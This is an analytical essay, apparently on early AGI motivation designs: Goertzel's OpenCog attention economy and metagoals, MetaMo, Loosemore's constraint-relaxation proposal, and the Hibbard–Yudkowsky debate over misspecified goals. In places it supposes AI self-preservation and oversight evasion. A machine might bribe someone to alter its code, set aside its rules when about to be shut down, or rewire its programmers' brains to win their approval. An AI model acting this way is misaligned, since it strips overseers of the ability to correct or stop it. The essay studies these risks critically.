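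Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, responded on SL4 within days. He put off a full commentary but singled out the link between height and abstraction as new to their discussions. He restated it as the idea that an AI's supergoals will be very abstract and its subgoals very concrete, and connected it with the diagrams in Goertzel's Novamente manuscript, where arrows showed simpler patterns dominating complex ones.

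The restatement exposes a weakness in the argument, because a more abstract concept need not be a higher purpose. A woman whose son has a rare disease may learn a great deal of general biology as a means to his recovery, even though biology is far more abstract than that goal. If human minds are dual networks, they can evidently put a concrete purpose above an abstract one for years. Goertzel would have to show that repeated self-modification removes this ability, and he offered only his intuition that it does.

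Goertzel argued more broadly that intuition is a poor guide to stability. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: supergoal stability*, quoted him as saying that predicting the stability of a complex system from first principles is very hard. Goertzel's example was the weather, where informal arguments about stability were popular until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s. This is equally a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's confidence that Friendliness would last and Goertzel's confidence that it would not. Some features of the weather are stable despite the chaos. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Oslo on a given day next year, but July will be warmer than January. Friendliness may or may not be stable in the same way.

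The values that Goertzel thought most likely to last do not protect people. He divided the values he wanted a machine to have into easy ones, which a programmer could define mathematically, and hard ones, which the machine would have to learn. The easy ones included finding new patterns and knowing a diverse set of them. The hard ones, which do protect people, involved life and happiness, and a young machine would have no concepts for these. He thought the easy values had a good chance of surviving drastic self-modification, and that the hard ones had "at least a prayer". He also pointed out that a machine could reach superhuman intelligence through mathematics and astronomical data without ever learning to tell whether a human being is happy.

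### Attention as a currency

A network with many goals needs a way to choose which to work on. By 2007, Novamente did this with a simulated economy, which Goertzel described in *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting* and OpenCog later adopted. In 2009, Ikle’, Pitt and colleagues set out its equations in *Economic Attention Networks*. They started from Hutter's result that very simple programs could be as intelligent as you like with enormous computing power, and concluded that the crux of the AGI problem is coping with limited time and memory. Goertzel was one of the paper's four authors, and he and Joel Pitt both listed the Singularity Institute as an affiliation, so the AGI builders and the institute overlapped.

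OpenCog calls every node and link in its network an atom. Each atom has a short-term importance, which affects how much processor time it gets, and a long-term importance, which affects whether it stays in memory. The two are separate currencies, and the total amount of each stays constant unless the system deliberately creates inflation or deflation. The money moves in four main ways:

- A central bank pays wages to atoms that the system's processes have found useful.
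- Atoms pay rent to the bank. In one version of the equations, an atom pays nothing if its short-term importance is below a twentieth of the recent maximum, and above that the rent rises with the logarithm of its importance.
- Atoms pass some of their importance to others that have tended to be important at the same time.
- If the total leaves its intended range, the bank can adjust the rent or impose a tax.

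The atoms with the most short-term importance make up the attentional focus, which the equations treat differently from the rest. A separate process deletes atoms with little long-term importance, similar to the way NARS forgets. This process could also delete a goal if the designers let goals compete for memory on the same terms as everything else.

Goals in OpenCog are atoms too. Probabilistic links record how useful each procedure is for achieving each goal. When the reasoning system has many possible inferences, it can pick among them with probabilities proportional to the importance of the atoms involved. When an inference proves useful, its atoms gain importance, which makes related inferences more likely next time. A goal can therefore direct processing without explicit commands, by increasing the importance of the atoms connected with it.

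In his 2007 paper, Goertzel imagined an agent hunting for Easter eggs in a simulated world. In an example based on this task, the agent has two goals, to find eggs and to answer its teacher, and 100 units of short-term importance to divide between them. To keep the arithmetic simple, each goal keeps half its share and passes the other half to the inferences that serve it. Searching under the bushes and recalling yesterday's hiding places both serve the first goal and split its contribution equally. Working out what the teacher means serves the second goal.

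The egg goal starts with 80 units of currency and the teacher goal with 20. Then the teacher calls out, and perception rewards the atoms connected with her. The bank recovers this currency through rent, mostly from the egg goal, until the egg goal has 30 units and the teacher goal has 70.

| Atom | Before the call | After the call |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of finding eggs | 40 | 15 |
| Goal of answering the teacher | 10 | 35 |
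| Searching under the bushes | 20 | 7.5 |
| Recalling hiding places | 20 | 7.5 |
| Working out what the teacher means | 10 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Before the call, the three inferences share 50 units, so the agent spends 40 per cent of its reasoning on searching, 40 per cent on recalling and 20 per cent on the teacher. Afterwards, searching and recalling get 15 per cent each and the teacher gets 70 per cent. If the designers also let the agent work only on atoms in its attentional focus, and an atom needs 8 units to be there, the agent stops reasoning about eggs.

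The egg goal lost processor time because the total is fixed and another goal needed it, not because eggs became less desirable. Importance measures how urgently the system should think about something, whereas utility measures how good it would be if it happened. A machine with a single supergoal would also have to decide what to think about next, and it could use the same economy to do so. Attention allocation is therefore compatible with Friendly AI, and the builders needed another argument to show that no single goal could govern the whole system.

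It does create a problem that a designer of either kind would have to solve. A goal of not hurting anyone may seem irrelevant for weeks and lose so much activation that the system fails to think of it when it matters. Adding activation to a safety goal would prevent this, but if the designers guaranteed MaximizeFriendliness 60 of the 100 units, everything else the agent had to think about would share the other 40.

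Ikle’ and colleagues tested the economy as a memory rather than as a way of pursuing goals. They stored patterns in the network and tried to retrieve them from noisy versions. They also proved that, for suitable settings, the importance values settle at a fixed point. In their experiments, the network could hold about as many memories as a standard Hopfield network of the same size, as long as each memory fit in the attentional focus. They left systematic experiments on how the economy interacts with reasoning for later work.

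### How much hierarchy remained

Novamente was more like Friendly AI than the phrase "no intrinsic hierarchy" suggests. It contained a PleasureNode, a loose equivalent of the brain's pleasure signals. According to Goertzel's essay of May 2002, the system's simplest goal was to increase this node's satisfaction. The designers wired the node so that its satisfaction rose when the system created new patterns, knew a diverse set of patterns, or preserved old ones that it had found valuable. Maximising pleasure over the long run was a difficult optimisation problem, and the system would have to invent many subgoals to solve it. Novamente therefore had a built-in measure of success with subgoals beneath it, much like the system Goertzel was criticising.

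He recommended this arrangement for AGI in general, with designers wiring in the top levels of the value network and teaching the lower ones. He argued that, for moral reasons, they should avoid any architecture that made such wiring impossible. For the hard values, he proposed a mechanism that let teachers raise the system's pleasure directly, for instance when it was with happy people, so that it learned to value their happiness.

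Practical work led him in the same direction. His group found that early prototypes needed a built-in goal of keeping themselves healthy. In principle, a machine could infer that it should look after itself because others would benefit, but a young system has to treat using up all its memory as bad from the start.

Ten years later, Goertzel and Pitt listed nine ways to make an open-source AGI more likely to be Friendly, with examples from OpenCog. The third was to develop stable, hierarchical goal systems. That same year, Goertzel told Muehlhauser that explicit goals would not strictly drive a highly intelligent system. The two positions are consistent if explicit goals are only part of what drives such a system. In a 2024 paper, Goertzel described PRIMUS, the cognitive design for OpenCog's successor, as a system that acts partly to pursue certain top-level goals and partly through other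 processes, including spontaneous self-organisation.

Goertzel's remaining disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how much control a system's top-level goals should have over it. In Goertzel's designs, those goals compete with processes that tend to keep going on their own. Yudkowsky regarded this tendency as an error to correct, but Goertzel didn't, so he needed another way to keep the goals in place.

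### Metagoals

The metagoals in the 2024 paper are meant to do this. Goertzel did not believe the usual alternatives would work. If designers make part of the code unalterable, the rest of the system will often find ways around it, or the machine may persuade or bribe somebody to alter the code. Appointing one AI as guardian of another raises the question of what goals the guardian has.

His first metagoal tells the machine to make each change in its goals smaller than the last. If G(t) stands for its goals at time t, N for an interval of time, and d for a measure of how different two sets of goals are, the machine should modify itself so that

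d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N))

where c is a fixed number below 1. Suppose c is 0.8 and the first change is 10 units. The next must be less than 8, the one after that less than 6.4, and so on, and all the changes together come to less than 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 units. The goals settle, but they may settle as far as 50 units from where the designers put them. Goertzel adds that chance events will keep disturbing them, so in practice they would go on trembling slightly.

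He then argues that the machine as a whole will behave, on average, like a contraction, a process that brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. By the Contraction Mapping Theorem, such a process has exactly one fixed point and approaches it from any starting point. Here the fixed point is a stable pattern of behaviour in which the probabilities of the machine's states stay the same from one long interval to the next.

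This step doesn't follow from the metagoal. The metagoal concerns only how a machine's goals differ from its own earlier goals, whereas a contraction brings two different starting points closer together. Two machines could run the same program, with one wanting to help people and the other wanting to hurt them. If neither ever changes its goals, both are stable, but their goals never get closer together.

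If the machines did behave as a contraction, the result would be worse for the designers, because machines that began with different goals would end up with the same probabilities over goals. The choice of starting goals would make no difference in the long run. Designers who want their choice to last need a weaker condition, under which machines that begin near good goals stay near them and machines that begin elsewhere may stay elsewhere. Goertzel lists the existence of several stable goal configurations among the ways his argument could fail, but anyone trying to preserve a particular goal needs it to be true.

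He lists six other ways. The metagoal might be too weak, or the environment too disruptive. Rare extreme events might undo the average effect. The machine might change in sudden jumps, or its later modifications might bypass the metagoal. The measure d might also leave out something important, so that the goals look steady while the machine drifts in other respects. He raised this last possibility in 2002, when he objected that a Friendliness node can look the same while its meaning changes. To detect such a change, d would have to compare the meanings of the goals as well as their wording.

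More elaborate versions also let the metagoal and the measure d change, since a smarter machine will presumably find better ways to compare goals. Successive changes to each must get smaller, and the machine uses its current measure to judge how different a new measure is. If the current measure misses some kinds of difference, the machine may accept a new measure that misses more.

A second family of metagoals lets the goals keep evolving, but only at a moderate pace. In one version, they may change by no more than an amount k in each interval. This limits the rate of change but not the total, so after 1,000 intervals the goals could have moved by 1,000k. For these cases Goertzel turns to Schauder's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point under three conditions. Roughly, the machine's possible patterns of behaviour must stay within a bounded region that a finite set of examples can approximate,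 any blend of two workable patterns must itself be workable, and small changes must have small effects. He suggests that hardware limits could satisfy the first condition for a time, though a limited set of possible machines can still include very dangerous ones.

Schauder's theorem shows that a fixed point exists, but not how to find it. The machine would have to search, perhaps by simulating many variants of itself, and Goertzel thinks this would best suit minds with computing resources far beyond ours. He expects a useful side effect, since a machine that has to predict its own variants has a reason to remain comprehensible to itself. Wang's machine is always short of time and memory, so it could hardly run such a search.

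Goertzel also sketches a hybrid that switches between metagoals as circumstances change. If the machine's ordinary goals remain badly unsatisfied for long enough, the hybrid lets them change faster. If survival or growth seems impossible under either kind of metagoal, the machine may set both aside and try "more adventurous self-modification". This is a serious gap in a safety measure, though it may be sensible for an organism in trouble. A machine whose operators were about to shut it down could conclude that it cannot survive under the existing rules, and so set them aside.

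The paper's claims about machines are unproven. Goertzel says its proofs are only sketches, and it reports no implementation. He hoped only to bias a machine's development in the right direction, and he wanted researchers to start trying such metagoals in existing systems.

### MetaMo

By then, Goertzel's group was rebuilding OpenCog mostly from scratch while keeping similar cognitive principles, as *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes. The redesign effort includes a motivational framework called MetaMo, which Ruiting Lian and Goertzel described in a paper for the 2025 AGI conference. *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, on the project's forum, advertises it as a way to ensure stability, adaptability and ethical alignment in open-ended systems.

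MetaMo treats an agent's motivation as a combination of its goals and its modulators. In each cycle, the agent first appraises its situation and then decides what to do, and the two steps together update its motivational state. If F stands for this update and x and y are two possible states, the framework requires, as Mikeda and Goertzel report, that

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) + ε, with c < 1

This is a contraction with some slack, ε. If c is 0.8 and ε is 2, two copies of an agent with different moods and priorities, going through the same events, will eventually be within 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 units of each other. The benefit is that a small disturbance can't grow into a large change of behaviour over a few cycles. But the condition also pulls together agents that start with different goals, so it has the same drawback as the metagoal argument. It limits how far an agent's motives can diverge,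 but doesn't make them the motives its designers chose.

MetaMo's two overgoals, which it calls individuation (preserving the agent's identity) and transcendence (growth), control how quickly the agent's state changes. Each cycle moves the state a fraction α of the way towards a new target:

α = α₀ × (1 − individuation) + β₀ × transcendence

Here α₀ and β₀ are constants, set in this example to 0.4 and 0.2. A cautious agent with an individuation of 0.9 and a transcendence of 0.1 has an α of 0.06. An adventurous one, with 0.2 and 0.8, has an α of 0.48. If a goal's weight is 0.5 and its new target is 1, the cautious agent raises the weight to 0.53 in one cycle, and the adventurous agent raises it to 0.74. If the target stays fixed, the cautious agent also approaches it, covering about 95 per cent of the distance after 50 cycles. The slower pace gives anyone monitoring the agent more time to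 notice the change.

A design has to satisfy the contraction condition, and adding two overgoals does not ensure that it does. Mikeda and Goertzel say they have not completed the mathematical connection between their own conversational agent's rule for scoring actions and MetaMo's guarantee.

singnet's *MetaMo Prototype* is an experimental program from the group behind Hyperon that chooses a research assistant's next action, such as answering, searching or asking for clarification. It keeps a lasting record of goals, anti-goals and modulators. Another Hyperon project, OmegaClaw, has produced an agent called Max. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel recounts how Max applied an abstract mathematical paper about honesty to its own past behaviour and modified itself accordingly. Its designer welcomed this change, but metagoals would have to deal with unwelcome ones.

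The prototype also provides a concrete example of the 2002 argument. It uses a large language model to turn each request into numbers for qualities such as urgency, ambiguity and need for evidence, which it then uses to update its goals and score its options. If the developers replaced the language model with one that rated urgency differently, the assistant would behave differently even though every goal in the record looked the same.

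## Loosemore's proposal of motivation by many weak constraints

In each of the builders' designs so far, an engineer could find the goals, as statements in NARS, demands in MicroPsi or nodes in Novamente. Richard Loosemore of Wells College proposed a machine in which no single part would hold the goals. Many weak constraints would together lead it to seek some things and avoid others, and it would think by the same kind of process.

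He set out the contrast in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014). The nanny is a machine that tries to maximise human pleasure and decides to put everyone on an intravenous drip. Loosemore thought people believed such stories because they assumed every future AI would belong to one broad class of designs.

### The logical machine and the swarm

Loosemore calls that class Canonical Logical AI. The machine's core contains symbols that stand for things in the world, rules for combining them into statements, a degree of truth for each statement, and functions for deriving new statements from old ones. Each symbol has a fairly clear meaning of its own, and none has internal machinery that could make combinations of symbols behave unpredictably. The machine may use a neural network to process camera images, as long as its core stays logical.

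A motivation and goal management system steers the core. It stores goals as statements, such as "maximise human pleasure", and breaks them into subgoals. It also contains an expected utility function that scores states of the world, and the machine tries to maximise this score. Loosemore saw this design as an extrapolation from the planning programs of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, which searched for actions that would reduce the difference between the present situation and the goal.

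Loosemore's alternative is a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence. Its units may have no meaning anyone could state and may well contain active machinery. Each unit keeps changing its state to fit better with the others. The constraints between units are weak, so each counts for or against a combination without requiring or forbidding it. Loosemore expected the motivation system to work in the same way. The machine might still calculate some utilities, but they would not be pivotal.

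One badly worded goal can spoil everything the logical machine does, whereas the swarm's knowledge of consent, pain, trust and the law would influence a plan as it formed.

These two classes combine choices that a designer could make separately. An engineer could train a neural network to predict the result of each possible action, then add a short routine that scores the results and picks the best. The network's units would have no clear meanings, but the machine would have an explicit utility function. NARS, by contrast, reasons with statements and degrees of truth but has no utility function over states of the world. So evidence that logic is a poor way to build a mind is not by itself evidence that capable minds won't maximise utility.

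### How constraint relaxation works

Loosemore took the mechanism from connectionism, the study of thinking through networks of simple units, which flourished in the 1980s. In 1986, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton asked in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* why people are smarter than machines that are quicker and more precise. People were far better at recognising objects in natural scenes, understanding language and making plans that suited the context. All these tasks involve many clues that mean little separately. A smudged letter that could be an H or an A looks like an H in the middle of "the" and like an A in the middle of "cat", because the neighbouring letters help readers identify it.

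Virtual Labs' *Parallel and distributed processing* describes the standard version of such a network. Each unit represents a hypothesis, and each connection represents a constraint between two hypotheses. The network is designed to satisfy as many constraints as possible, and a goodness-of-fit score measures how well it does so.

Consider a medical robot whose network has three units, each of which is either on or off:

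- H: the patient is happy
- D: the robot gives a drug without consent
- R: the robot respects the patient's refusal

The connection between H and D has a weight of +1, because the drug lifts people's mood. The one between H and R has a weight of +2, because people are happier when others respect their wishes. The one between D and R has a weight of −3, because giving the drug would override the refusal. The score is the sum of the weights of all connections between units that are both on. The network updates one unit at a time, switching it only if that raises the score.

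| Units that are on | Score |
|---|---|
| None, or only one | 0 |
| H and D | 1 |
| H and R | 2 |
| D and R | −3 |
| H, D and R | 1 + 2 − 3 = 0 |

If the network starts with H and R on, its score is 2. Switching on D would lower the score to 0, so the robot rejects the drug. It needs no rule against drugging people, because the conflict with R outweighs the benefit to H.

If the network starts with H and D on, its score is 1. Switching on R would lower the score to 0, and so would switching off either H or D. The network therefore stays with the bad plan, even though a better one exists. To reach the better plan, it would have to switch D off and R on, and either change alone would lower the score.

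Now suppose only H is on, as if someone had only asked the robot to make the patient happy. Switching on either D or R would raise the score. The network settles on the good plan if it evaluates R first and on the bad plan if it evaluates D first.

Designers can reduce this problem by adding noise, so that the network sometimes accepts a lower score. If the noise fades slowly enough, the network will nearly always end with H and R on. But noise only helps the network reach the state that scores highest under its weights. Suppose the robot learned mostly from patients who looked contented after a dose, and the weight between H and D rose to +4. The network could start with H and R on, for a score of 2. It would then switch on D, raising the score to 3, and switch off R, raising it to 4, so the robot would abandon a good plan for a bad one.

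Loosemore could fairly object that his design was supposed to exploit context, and three units provide hardly any. Adding context helps if it is already active. Suppose the network had ten more units for considerations such as trust, dignity and the law, each with a weight of −1 to D and +1 to each of the other nine. Once these ten are on, they keep D off firmly. But if the network starts with only H and D on, switching on any one of the ten lowers the score by 1, so all ten stay off. The bad plan remains stable with a score of 1, although the best state now scores 47.

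If something outside the network held R on permanently, the robot would reject the drug from any starting state with H on, at least with the original weights. However, its safety would depend heavily on one fixed unit, and Loosemore intended his design to avoid relying on any single part.

### Whether the motives would last

Loosemore's view of how firmly a machine would hold its motives changed over the years. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (Loosemore, 2005), a post to SL4, he described an intellect with separate motivation modules underneath it. A machine that understood these modules could decide to change them. Loosemore wrote that he sometimes lost patience with his son and shouted, and that he would permanently switch off his anger module if he could. An AI could do this, so he thought its initial motives probably did not determine its final ones.

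Loosemore even imagined a machine with no motive except curiosity, which would read about motivation and choose what to enjoy. He expected it to lean towards compassion, because amoral motives might lead it to destroy sentient beings, which are rare. He admitted that this wasn't inevitable. It isn't clear why it would even be likely, since a machine that is only curious has no reason to mind if something rare disappears. Loosemore presumably regretted shouting because he loved his son, and the machine has no such motive.

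In *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, Loosemore (2011) claimed nearly the opposite of his earlier view. He compared thinking to a soup of molecules that keep joining into larger structures. Signals from the senses fix the state of some units, and the rest organise themselves around these seeds. The motivation system supplies more seeds through a diffuse collection of units that push the mind to want certain things and to seek them in certain ways.

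Loosemore argued that a machine that begins with broad empathy for humans can't develop a bizarre new motive that breaks many of its constraints, because so many of them reinforce one another. It is "always settling back toward a large global attractor", a pattern it returns to from many different states. If it redesigned itself, it would keep its motives consistent with the original ones. In his view, random damage would be no more likely to make it violent than a cosmic ray would be to give someone a working third arm.

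Loosemore expected the machine to preserve its original motives, which put him closer to Yudkowsky and Bostrom than to Wang. This is the first premise of the argument that general AI is dangerous. Bad motives would be as stable as good ones, as in Yudkowsky's design. If thousands of mutually reinforcing constraints made a machine contemptuous of people, its designers could not fix it by correcting a few of them.

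Having many constraints also doesn't guarantee one large attractor. The three-unit network has two stable plans, and larger networks can have a great many. Watson, Buckley and Mills (2009) studied networks in which the best states were practically out of reach, because only an exponentially small share of starting points led to them. They let a network strengthen the connections between units that were active together in the states where it settled. Eventually the changed network had a single attractor, which satisfied the original constraints very well. So learning can produce the kind of attractor that Loosemore described. But if the original constraints favour drugging the patient, the network will learn to settle on that very reliably.

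Loosemore's argument is strongest if the constraints go wrong independently. If each of 1,000 constraints independently has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, there is practically no chance that most are wrong. But if the machine learned all of them from the same misleading experience, that experience could corrupt most of them.

### Whether the score is a utility function

One might object that Loosemore's swarm has a utility function, in the form of its score, because a network that always raises its score seems to be maximising something. The physicist John Hopfield showed in 1982 that certain networks steadily reduce a quantity he called energy, which is the score with its sign reversed. Watson and colleagues note that one can interpret this reduction as a local optimisation of constraints. Smolensky (1986), in *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems*, developed a similar account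 in which the quantity that rises is harmony.

Unlike a utility function, which rates states of the world, the score rates how well the parts of the network's own state fit together. A network given a photograph of a burning house should settle on "the house is on fire" with a high score, because that interpretation fits the flames, the smoke and the fire engine. The high score doesn't mean that the fire is good. Likewise, the medical robot's network gives H and R a score of 2 whether or not the patient is actually happy.

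The two become harder to separate when the units describe plans and the machine carries out the plan it settles on. Even then, the weights mix facts with preferences. The connection between H and D is positive because of a fact about the drug, that it lifts people's mood, and nothing in the network represents how much happiness is worth. An expected utility maximiser keeps probabilities separate from utilities, so if it learns that a drug works better than expected, it changes only the probabilities. In the swarm, learning this could change the weight between H and D and make the robot more likely to override a refusal.

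The network also doesn't reliably maximise its own score. It can stay at H and D indefinitely, whereas an expected utility maximiser that compared H and D with H and R, using the scores as utilities, would pick H and R.

Some swarms have no such score. Hopfield's result assumes that each connection is equally strong in both directions and that the units change one at a time. For example, unit B might switch to match unit A, while A switches to the opposite of B. If both start off and they take turns, A comes on, B comes on, A goes off, and B goes off. No score could rise at every step, because the network is back where it began. Loosemore allowed his units to have active internal machinery, so his description doesn't ensure that they would meet Hopfield's conditions.

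*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) also distinguishes energy from motivation. It accepts that one can understand the structures that encode knowledge in any physical system as energetic constraints, but holds that desire and value require more. It claims that only living agents use entropy to generate actions from within, and that simulated agents lack true motivation of their own. This view supports the reply to the energy objection, but it would also count against Loosemore's machine if the machine ran as an ordinary computer simulation.

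Loosemore had already warned against confusing a description with a mechanism. In a 2006 exchange on SL4, which he reposted in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), Yudkowsky bet that he could describe how an expected-utility reasoner with infinite computing power would handle any three subtleties of real intelligence that Loosemore named. Loosemore answered that Ptolemy's followers could have said the same about the planets, because enough epicycles (circles moving on circles) could fit any observed motion even though planets don't contain epicycles.

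Still, a description may predict well enough even if it gets the mechanism wrong, as Ptolemy's astronomy did for centuries. So although the energy objection does not show that a swarm contains a utility function, some other utility function might still describe what the swarm does in the world.

### Seven billion examples

Loosemore's main evidence was that in 2014 there were "precisely zero" logical machines working at or near the human level, but about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences, namely people. He thought nobody should call any behaviour of logical AGIs inevitable when no such AGI existed.

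If human minds do work by constraint relaxation, they show that such a system can be generally intelligent. But all seven billion people inherited much the same design, so they don't count as seven billion separate tests. The count also compares evolved brains with engineered machines, and nobody had built an artificial swarm with human abilities by 2014 either. In 1800, millions of birds could fly by flapping and no machine could fly with fixed wings, but nobody could tell from this whether fixed wings would work.

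Connectionism was also better supported as an account of perception and memory than of what people want. Neural networks have since become the leading approach to AI, which supports Loosemore's preference for units without clear meanings. But today's language models are a poor test of his proposal, because they compute each piece of text by passing signals through a fixed series of layers rather than by letting units adjust to one another until they settle.

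Humans are much less encouraging as evidence of safety. When asked in 2011 whether he meant that humans were safe, Loosemore said that calling them "not safe" was a mild understatement. He blamed selfish and aggressive modules that evolution had added to the altruistic ones. He expected an AGI without the selfish and aggressive modules to be "an altruistic saint".

That plan requires the modules to be cleanly separable. Michael Wilson (2005), responding to an earlier version of the proposal in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, wrote that nobody knew how modular the human brain was in this respect. The design in the 2014 paper makes the difficulty worse because it spreads motivation across the same kind of network that does the thinking, so there may be no single part that could be removed to eliminate aggression.

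Kindness can also go badly wrong without aggression. In the 1940s, doctors who wanted to relieve suffering lobotomised thousands of psychiatric patients, and in 1949 the operation's inventor won a Nobel Prize. The doctors had plenty of context, including knowledge of consent and dignity. Like the robot that starts with H and D on, they had settled on a plan that fitted much of what they believed.

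Loosemore's own theory of complex systems gives another reason for caution. In 2006 he argued that when many simple units interact and adapt, people usually cannot derive the behaviour of the whole from the rules for the parts. His example was Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules about neighbouring squares produce patterns that travel across the board. He concluded that absolute guarantees of Friendliness were impossible if working AGIs were complex in this sense. But in that case, nobody could infer from a system's many weak constraints alone that it would stay benevolent, and someone would have to build it and observe its behaviour.

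In 2005 Loosemore had suggested putting different motivation systems into small artificial minds, letting them interact in simple virtual worlds, and looking for signs of breakdown when they faced threats. Wilson granted that the idea did not appear unreasonable, but he called both the work and what Loosemore hoped to generalise from it "ridiculously unsafe and overoptimistic". He wrote that designing a Friendly motivation system by trial and error would "probably get everyone killed". The work would hardly be dangerous while the minds were simple. Wilson's doubt about generalising is harder to answer, because a motive that was stable in a simple mind might not be stable in a much more capable one.

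Loosemore never published a working swarm relaxation AGI. He kept most of his design private because he believed that the mechanisms that made its motives safe would also make the machine very powerful. Other researchers therefore had no weights or behaviour to examine. In his 2014 paper, he mostly attacked the logical machine, which he accused of treating its own conclusions as correct even when it had information that they could be wrong.

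## Whether an intelligent machine would act on a goal it knows to be a mistake

Loosemore complained that the logical machine trusts its own conclusions too much. This continued an older argument between Hibbard and Yudkowsky about badly specified goals. Hibbard thought a superintelligent machine would be too clever to act on such a goal, and Loosemore later took the same view. Yudkowsky thought the machine might fully understand that the goal was a mistake and still pursue it.

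### The smiling faces

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed giving machines emotional values that depend on human happiness. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines, which would get positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy.

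In a paper circulated as a draft in 2006 and published in 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligent machine that tries to bring about whatever a neural network classes as a smile. The network has learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. If it also classes a microscopic picture of a smiley face as a smile, the machine might fill the galaxy with such pictures. The machine would have seemed to work well during development, when it couldn't yet make them. Yudkowsky called this a technical failure, in which the code runs as written but doesn't do what its programmers think it does.

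In a June 2006 reply on SL4, quoted in Yudkowsky's blog post *Magical Categories*, Hibbard wrote that a superintelligence could have better recognition than any human being and "will certainly not be fooled" by tiny smileys. Yudkowsky responded that this was a general problem with learning from examples and rewards, and that one could always appeal to some unspecified algorithm that didn't have it. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky was relying on primitive systems and had not demonstrated a general problem. He wanted Yudkowsky to say clearly whether reinforcement learning must fail. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called the scenario contradictory, because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face.

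Both descriptions could be true of the same machine if one part makes the plans and another scores the results. The planner might distinguish smileys from people perfectly, while the scoring network, which engineers froze years earlier, does not. A small error in the scores could be enough to make the machine favor smileys. Suppose the network scores a human smile at 0.99 and a microscopic one at 0.01, and the machine adds up the scores. If the matter in one person could make a billion microscopic smileys, together they would score 10 million, compared with 0.99 for the person's smile.

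A better network might score them at zero, as Hibbard expected. But the machine would look for whatever scored highest, including things nobody had thought to include in the training data. Researchers have since found that image classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs can mislabel, with high confidence, images made to fool them.

Yudkowsky added in 2011 that even if the network excluded every smiley and smiling doll, the machine would fill the galaxy with smiling human faces. Recognising smiles perfectly doesn't make them a good goal. This objection is less damaging to Hibbard's actual proposal, which also used voices and body language and was meant to detect happiness. Hibbard also said in 2006 that he had moved beyond the hard-wired version.

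### Checking the code against the intention

An AI has no mind apart from its code. If it reviews its goals, some part of the code makes it do so, and the code also supplies the standard it uses. Yudkowsky thought people found Hibbard's objection convincing because they imagined a "ghost-in-the-machine", a mind that reads its code as a set of instructions and declines to follow any that are obviously mistaken.

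Loosemore answered that programmers could add code that checks the machine's motivation against their stated intentions. Yudkowsky had called such a check "an extremely good idea", but he warned that a machine trying to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that was supposed to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains first. He accused Yudkowsky of assuming that efficiency outranks every other directive, and said designers could rank it lower.

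The answer depends on how the check works. If the machine is meant to maximise the programmers' satisfaction, rewiring them may be the best way to do it, whether or not the machine values efficiency. If the check instead blocks every action until the programmers approve, the machine would need their approval to rewire them, and they would refuse, so Loosemore is right that this kind of check would stop the plan.

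Asking the programmers for approval would work only if they understood what they were approving. When Loosemore defended his argument on LessWrong in 2015, a commenter pointed out that the machine would have to translate its plans from its own concepts into human ones, and that programmers could approve a terrible plan if the translation was poor. Loosemore suggested that the machine check whether a plan gives people choices or forces something on them. If the plan used force, the machine would consult a sample of people first. The commenter replied that the machine's concept of force might match ours in most cases but differ in important ones, such as manipulating people through text. Loosemore thought many weak constraints would prevent this, because they would connect manipulation with deception, deception with harm, and harm with unfriendliness.

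### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

Loosemore's general argument has five steps:

1. A superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong.
2. It plans to put everyone on a dopamine drip, and its makers tell it that the plan results from a design error.
3. If it goes ahead anyway, it is following a Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, which treats its conclusions as correct whatever the evidence.
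4. This doctrine contradicts what the machine knows about its own reasoning.
5. No machine with such a large contradiction at its core could be superintelligent, so the disaster scenarios are incoherent.

The first step is hard to dispute. Loosemore points out that abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, that new information can overturn old knowledge, and that probabilities can be wrong. An update to the reasoning engine can have unexpected effects. A machine with limited resources must also cut some searches short, and its conclusion may depend on where it stops.

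In the third step, the machine could give a conclusion a probability of 90 per cent and still follow the doctrine, as long as nothing it learned later could make it question how it reached that conclusion. Loosemore thought Muehlhauser and Helm had assumed the doctrine when they made their Golem Genie take instructions literally. He also argued that only a machine bound by it would pursue resources as single-mindedly as Omohundro predicted.

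The fourth step is weaker, because a machine can know that it makes mistakes and still act on its conclusions. If it is 99 per cent sure of each of 1,000 conclusions, it should expect about ten to be wrong, but it may have good reason to act on any one of them. It would be irrational only if it ignored evidence against a particular conclusion. So the argument depends on which of the nanny's conclusions the makers' complaint counts against.

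### Knowing without caring

In 2013, Rob Bensinger replied on LessWrong to an earlier version of the argument, with the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care." In that version, Loosemore said that a machine too confused to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would also misunderstand electricity and weapons, and so would be no threat. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence should understand what people meant, perhaps better than they did, but argued that this understanding wouldn't give it a motive to do what they meant.

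Suppose the nanny's goal is to raise dopamine levels. Its makers' complaint is excellent evidence that they never wanted it to have this goal, but not that the drip will fail to raise dopamine. The machine can believe everything they tell it about what they wanted and still continue, because the plan is a mistake relative to their intentions but not relative to its goal. People who use contraception are in a similar position. They may know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but this doesn't give them a reason to have children.

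Loosemore later gave the example of a gardening machine that has to pick strawberries for the kitchen. Its planner chooses a flamethrower, although the machine knows that this will turn the fruit to charcoal. The plan would fail to achieve the machine's own goal, so a competent machine would drop it even if it cared nothing about its makers' intentions. The example doesn't settle the argument, because the nanny's plan would achieve the nanny's goal.

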